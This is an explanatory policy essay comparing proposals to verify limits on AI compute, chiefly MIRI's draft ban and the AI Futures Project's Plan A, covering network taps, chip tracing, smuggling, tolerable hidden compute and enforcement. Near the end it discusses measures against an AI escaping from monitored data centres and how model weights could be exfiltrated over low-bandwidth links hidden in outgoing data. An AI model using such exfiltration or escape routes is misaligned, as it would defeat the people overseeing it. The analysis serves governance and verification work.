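MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026) reports that two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototype network taps. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (2026) makes taps the standard source of evidence. The owner would commit to a record of the chips' traffic when the record is made, and inspectors would later examine random samples of it in a room with no outside connection. The existing prototypes do not show that the taps would survive an attack by a state's laboratory.

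MIRI is also testing a simpler device that limits how fast chips can exchange data. Training needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model, so a suitable limit could block training while still letting the chips run models. The device also reveals less about the owner's work because it monitors only the amount and pattern of traffic. However, the low-communication methods that let a company train over the internet might also help a state train under such a limit.

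### MIRI's ban

Scher and colleagues assume that members may run projects secretly and that countries outside the agreement may run them openly. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, which could admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the checks, but the United States and China would each also verify compliance independently.

The draft requires little new technology at first. National police and intelligence agencies would search for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, informants and inspections of suspicious sites. Supply-chain controls would catch new chips. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored data centres, and on-chip mechanisms would later replace some of their work.

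The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms, which can't be detected by counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers.

The medium-sized training runs that the draft permits would give inspectors a second source of evidence. These runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. This might catch a careless company, but a state with a secret project would keep its new methods out of the monitored runs.

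The draft's threshold is low enough that 80 hidden H100s could break the ban within a year, since each chip performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year at 40% utilisation. Clusters that small are hard to find, so some violations would probably go unnoticed.

An evader could break the ban without building a dangerous model. Matching Grok 4's training compute would take about 40,000 H100s running for a year. The ban's threshold is low enough to give verifiers a wide margin, since a frontier model would take several hundred times more compute than the smallest violation.

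That margin shrinks as algorithms improve. If their efficiency triples each year, about 4,400 chips could do after two years what takes 40,000 now. If it grows by 50% a year, the same job would still take about 18,000. This is why the draft's restrictions on research matter so much. Scher and colleagues think that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI would weaken it.

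### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The plan would delay superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at every intellectual task) from about 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not a listed author, describes the plan in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten.

The plan assumes that the American and Chinese governments will each cheat as much as they can. The two governments would first take joint control of new chips by telling designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, with auditors from both countries checking. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and move almost all of them to licensed data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites". Each side could send auditors to the other's whitesites.

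All new training would stop at first, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Companies would later resume training under a capability limit that both countries would raise at the same rate.

Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. In an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the hardware at under $10 billion. The hardware would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, so expense is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

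Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. But owners might not declare them, and Epoch AI could use public records to trace only about 78% of leading AI chips to an owner.

Governments could do better by demanding records that researchers cannot see, but they would still need China's help with smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3% of the world's compute, twice the share that Plan A expects to stay hidden. The chips already smuggled will matter less as total compute grows, and would be 0.3% of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents in 2029.

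Alexander also applies the remaining 1.5% to two different totals, first all existing chips and later only China's. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the world's stock was about 300,000 H100-equivalents, while 1.5% of the chips inside China was about 27,000.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert Chinese project would have 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's compute, which fits the larger number better. If China held about a tenth of the world's compute, as it does now, the top of that range would be 14% of its chips, and American auditors would see 86% of them rather than 98.5%.

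### Governments police companies, and the agreement checks governments

Rodriguez and Cox explain that under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the results. MIRI's draft similarly gives domestic police a large part of the search for chips. This makes sense because a government can search offices, question staff and seize chips, while foreign inspectors need its consent to do so.

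Private evaders are mainly a problem for domestic police, who can use purchase records and informants. Foreign inspectors and intelligence agencies can then concentrate on whether the government is honest.

It is hard to tell a dishonest government from one that criminals have fooled. Suppose 2,000 chips disappear in a country that has declared 200,000. An honest government would report the theft and open an investigation. A government that had taken the chips itself could do the same, since its own police would write the report.

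Under the articles on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a private group's acts count as a state's if the group acts on that state's instructions or under its direction or control, but proving this would usually require a witness or intercepted messages.

An agreement could make each government answerable for every missing chip on its territory, whoever took it, for instance by deducting missing chips from the number the country may use. Governments would then have a reason to catch smugglers rather than protect them. But an honest government would be penalized for crimes it had tried to prevent, so negotiators would probably have to allow for small losses.

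A state can gain compute by tolerating smugglers, without directing them. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argues that China has a long history of smuggling American technology, with few criminal or civil penalties for those involved. The motive to smuggle chips is strong, since only two of 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. CNAS also cites reports that one smuggler handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s.

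China might behave differently under an agreement it had signed, and verifiers could test how hard it was trying to enforce the agreement instead of trusting its statistics. Inspectors could, for instance, try to buy restricted chips. If shops still sold them openly a year after the agreement began, that would be good evidence that the police were not trying to stop the sales.

**A company acting for a state** poses a harder problem, because the government can deny involvement and punish the company for show. Proving the government's role would be difficult. For example, Huawei's purchases of TSMC dies through shell companies served the Chinese government's aim of building up its own AI industry, but this does not prove that the government ordered them.

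The American response also partly targeted the supplier. IFP's *The H20 Problem* mentions a possible $1 billion fine for TSMC. Such penalties give suppliers a reason to vet their customers more carefully, whether or not anyone can prove a government was involved. They would not deter a Chinese supplier that was complicit in the scheme.

A government can also end an inquiry before outsiders learn how much it knew, as Pakistan did when it pardoned A. Q. Khan. An agreement would need to give foreign investigators access to suspects and their records.

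A country outside the agreement could shelter companies from both the police and inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up with the current frontier in perhaps two years. They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining. Countries that refused would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and visa bans, and possibly more forceful action.

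Alexander is less concerned. Plan A would eventually give other countries a role as observers and a share of the benefits, but he considers this a courtesy because none of them can do much with AI alone. The difference in concern arises because Plan A lets open projects keep training. A sheltered company with 10,000 H100s would be far behind those projects, but it could lead the world under an agreement that stopped everyone else from training.

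A country outside the coalition would have trouble replacing its chips, since the coalition would control almost all the chip factories. But countries other than the United States and China already have a few million H100-equivalents between them. If one of these countries sheltered an evader, verifiers would have to rely on satellites, spies and trade records until the chips wore out.

### How much hidden compute is tolerable

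Under Plan A, a hidden project has to compete with a growing open industry. That industry has 100 million H100-equivalents in 2029, a thousand times as many as a covert site with 100,000. Alexander reports an estimate that even the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

In a discussion with readers, a writer from the AI Futures Project argued that 100,000 hidden chips would give a covert project little advantage under Plan A but might give it a large one after a general shutdown of the open industry. The writer imagined a world that had dismantled its chip factories and was still negotiating in 2040 about how to restart AI. By then, a covert project might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. The writer added that it was not obvious which plan would be safer.

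| Gain in the hidden project's algorithms | Its 100,000 chips do the work of | Share of the 100 million in open research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 10-fold | 1 million | 1% |
| 100-fold | 10 million | 10% |

The last column overstates the covert project's relative position because it assumes that open projects make no progress after 2029. Even with a 100-fold gain, the covert project would have a tenth of the open industry's effective compute. After a shutdown, the same project would have no rival.

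The reader who had proposed dismantling the factories replied that, as they understood it, chips mostly fail after about five years, and a covert project could not buy new ones. Over five years, 100,000 H100s perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, and the project would never get more than that, however long the shutdown lasted. A state could make its supply last longer by keeping some chips unused, but that would also slow the project.

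The reader also thought that espionage would be more than 70% likely to expose a covert project, and that countries serious enough to destroy their own factories would probably bomb it. Both governments would foresee this and might not attempt one. Another participant objected that each country could still gain power by building slightly more capable AI than the other, even if both feared the technology.

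Plan A may be more exposed than a shutdown in another way, because it leaves much more to seize, including huge amounts of compute and many robots. The reader argued that if a covert project built a smarter AI, it could use that AI to plan the seizure of a few percent of the monitored clusters. Three percent of 200 million H100-equivalents is 6 million, which is 60 times the original hidden stock.

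Plan A also begins with a pause, during which a hidden project would be trying to catch up with a frontier that isn't advancing. The 500,000 H100-equivalents in the scenario's covert branch could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in each year of that pause. Plan A can therefore tolerate the least hidden compute at the start, when the monitoring technology is also newest.

### When a small stock becomes more useful

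The strongest objection to tolerating hidden compute is that a covert project can use research that others publish. Plan A would require companies to publish their research on algorithms, partly so that none could profit from keeping a discovery secret, and a covert project could read all of it.

The AI Futures Project accepts this drawback because it wants most progress to come from adding chips. According to a participant in the discussion, one of the plan's writers has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic research would have to come from regulation rather than publication. The amount of hidden compute that can be tolerated therefore depends on how well regulators can judge which research is safe to allow.

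Keeping a very efficient algorithm secret would help against companies and criminal groups but not against the two leading states. If American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, as one reader proposed, both governments would learn of any such algorithm. Each could then run it in secret, and neither could be sure that the other wasn't doing so. Publishing the algorithm would give it to everyone else as well.

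A sudden breakthrough could make even a small stock of chips dangerous. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader asks how the plan accounts for a covert project that rushes to develop a brain-like design. The reader recalls that a fictional company in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, uses 4 × 10^28 FLOP to develop an AI called Agent-5. One hundred thousand H100s would take about 32 years to develop Agent-5, or about four months with algorithms 100 times as efficient.

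The reply to fears of a sudden leap is that designs needing far less compute than frontier ones have rarely appeared, and that Plan A would not make them more common. This is reasonable, but steady progress can produce the same gain. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it rises 100-fold in a little over four years. If it grows 50% a year, the same rise takes about 11 years, which is longer than Plan A's delay.

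A covert project might also skip training and steal a finished model. If the model needed 13 H100s to run, as the largest openly available ones do, 100,000 hidden chips could run about 7,700 copies. The copies could work on AI research, or the state could train the model further for military use. Either would take much less compute than developing the model from scratch.

Plan A's measures to stop an AI from escaping would also hinder a state that wanted to steal a model's weights. Whitesites would have such slow outside connections that sending out the weights would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. But a connection that took 20 years to send a terabyte would carry only about 13 kilobits a second, enough text for perhaps a few dozen users. A site with millions of customers would need a much faster connection, and inspectors would have to check its outgoing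 data for hidden weights.

### Sovereignty, secrecy and the response to cheating

A government may refuse these checks even if it intends to comply. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, asks who would inspect data centres with military links. He also argues that Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least likely to accept. Beijing would see an agreement that preserved America's lead as containment.

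Better monitoring devices may make an agreement easier to accept, but they cannot settle who should be ahead. Harack and colleagues expect research and changes in state policy over the next few years to lower the cost of verification and the security risks. They are much less optimistic about detailed rules on mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons, where inspectors would have to get close to military secrets.

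An inspector who can see a model's weights could steal them, and data from a network tap might reveal how a company trains its models. Isolated rooms and random samples limit what inspectors learn, but both sides would have to trust the equipment in the room.

Some critics worry more about the verifiers than about the evaders. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that Plan A would let the American and Chinese governments monitor all compute in real time. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate power. They would limit verification to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any penalty a monitoring device could impose, such as switching off chips. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would also affect small companies and university laboratories.

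Even good evidence may not lead to a response. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises the plan's methods for counting chips but points out that a verification system only produces evidence. The same critic adds in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* that the people in charge can still explain the evidence away, whether to save the agreement, to avoid a crisis or because their own country was cheating too.

The AI Futures Project's estimate of 0.1% to 1.4% includes whatever China could divert without leaving unambiguous evidence. American agencies might therefore have good reason to suspect a project within that range, and the US government would have to decide whether to act on that suspicion.

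A would-be cheat has to consider the whole chain:

chance of a response = chance of detection × chance that leaders accept the evidence × chance that they act

If, to use invented figures, detection is 70% likely and each of the two later steps is 50% likely, the chance of a response is about 18%. Raising the chance of detection to 90% would increase it to about 23%, while leaving detection at 70% and making both later steps 80% likely would increase it to about 45%. In this example, better procedures for judging evidence would deter a state more than better satellites would.

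Under Plan A, each country's newest computers would stand on territory the other could reach, and the ultimate threat is that the other could destroy them. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan offers no clear way to settle disputes before that point. A threat to destroy a rival's most valuable investments is hard to believe when the dispute is over a few thousand missing chips.

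MIRI's draft has more enforcement steps, beginning with diplomacy and sanctions. Smaller penalties are easier to carry out but may take too long to work. A state with 100,000 hidden H100s would need 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, and it could spend much of that time disputing the evidence.
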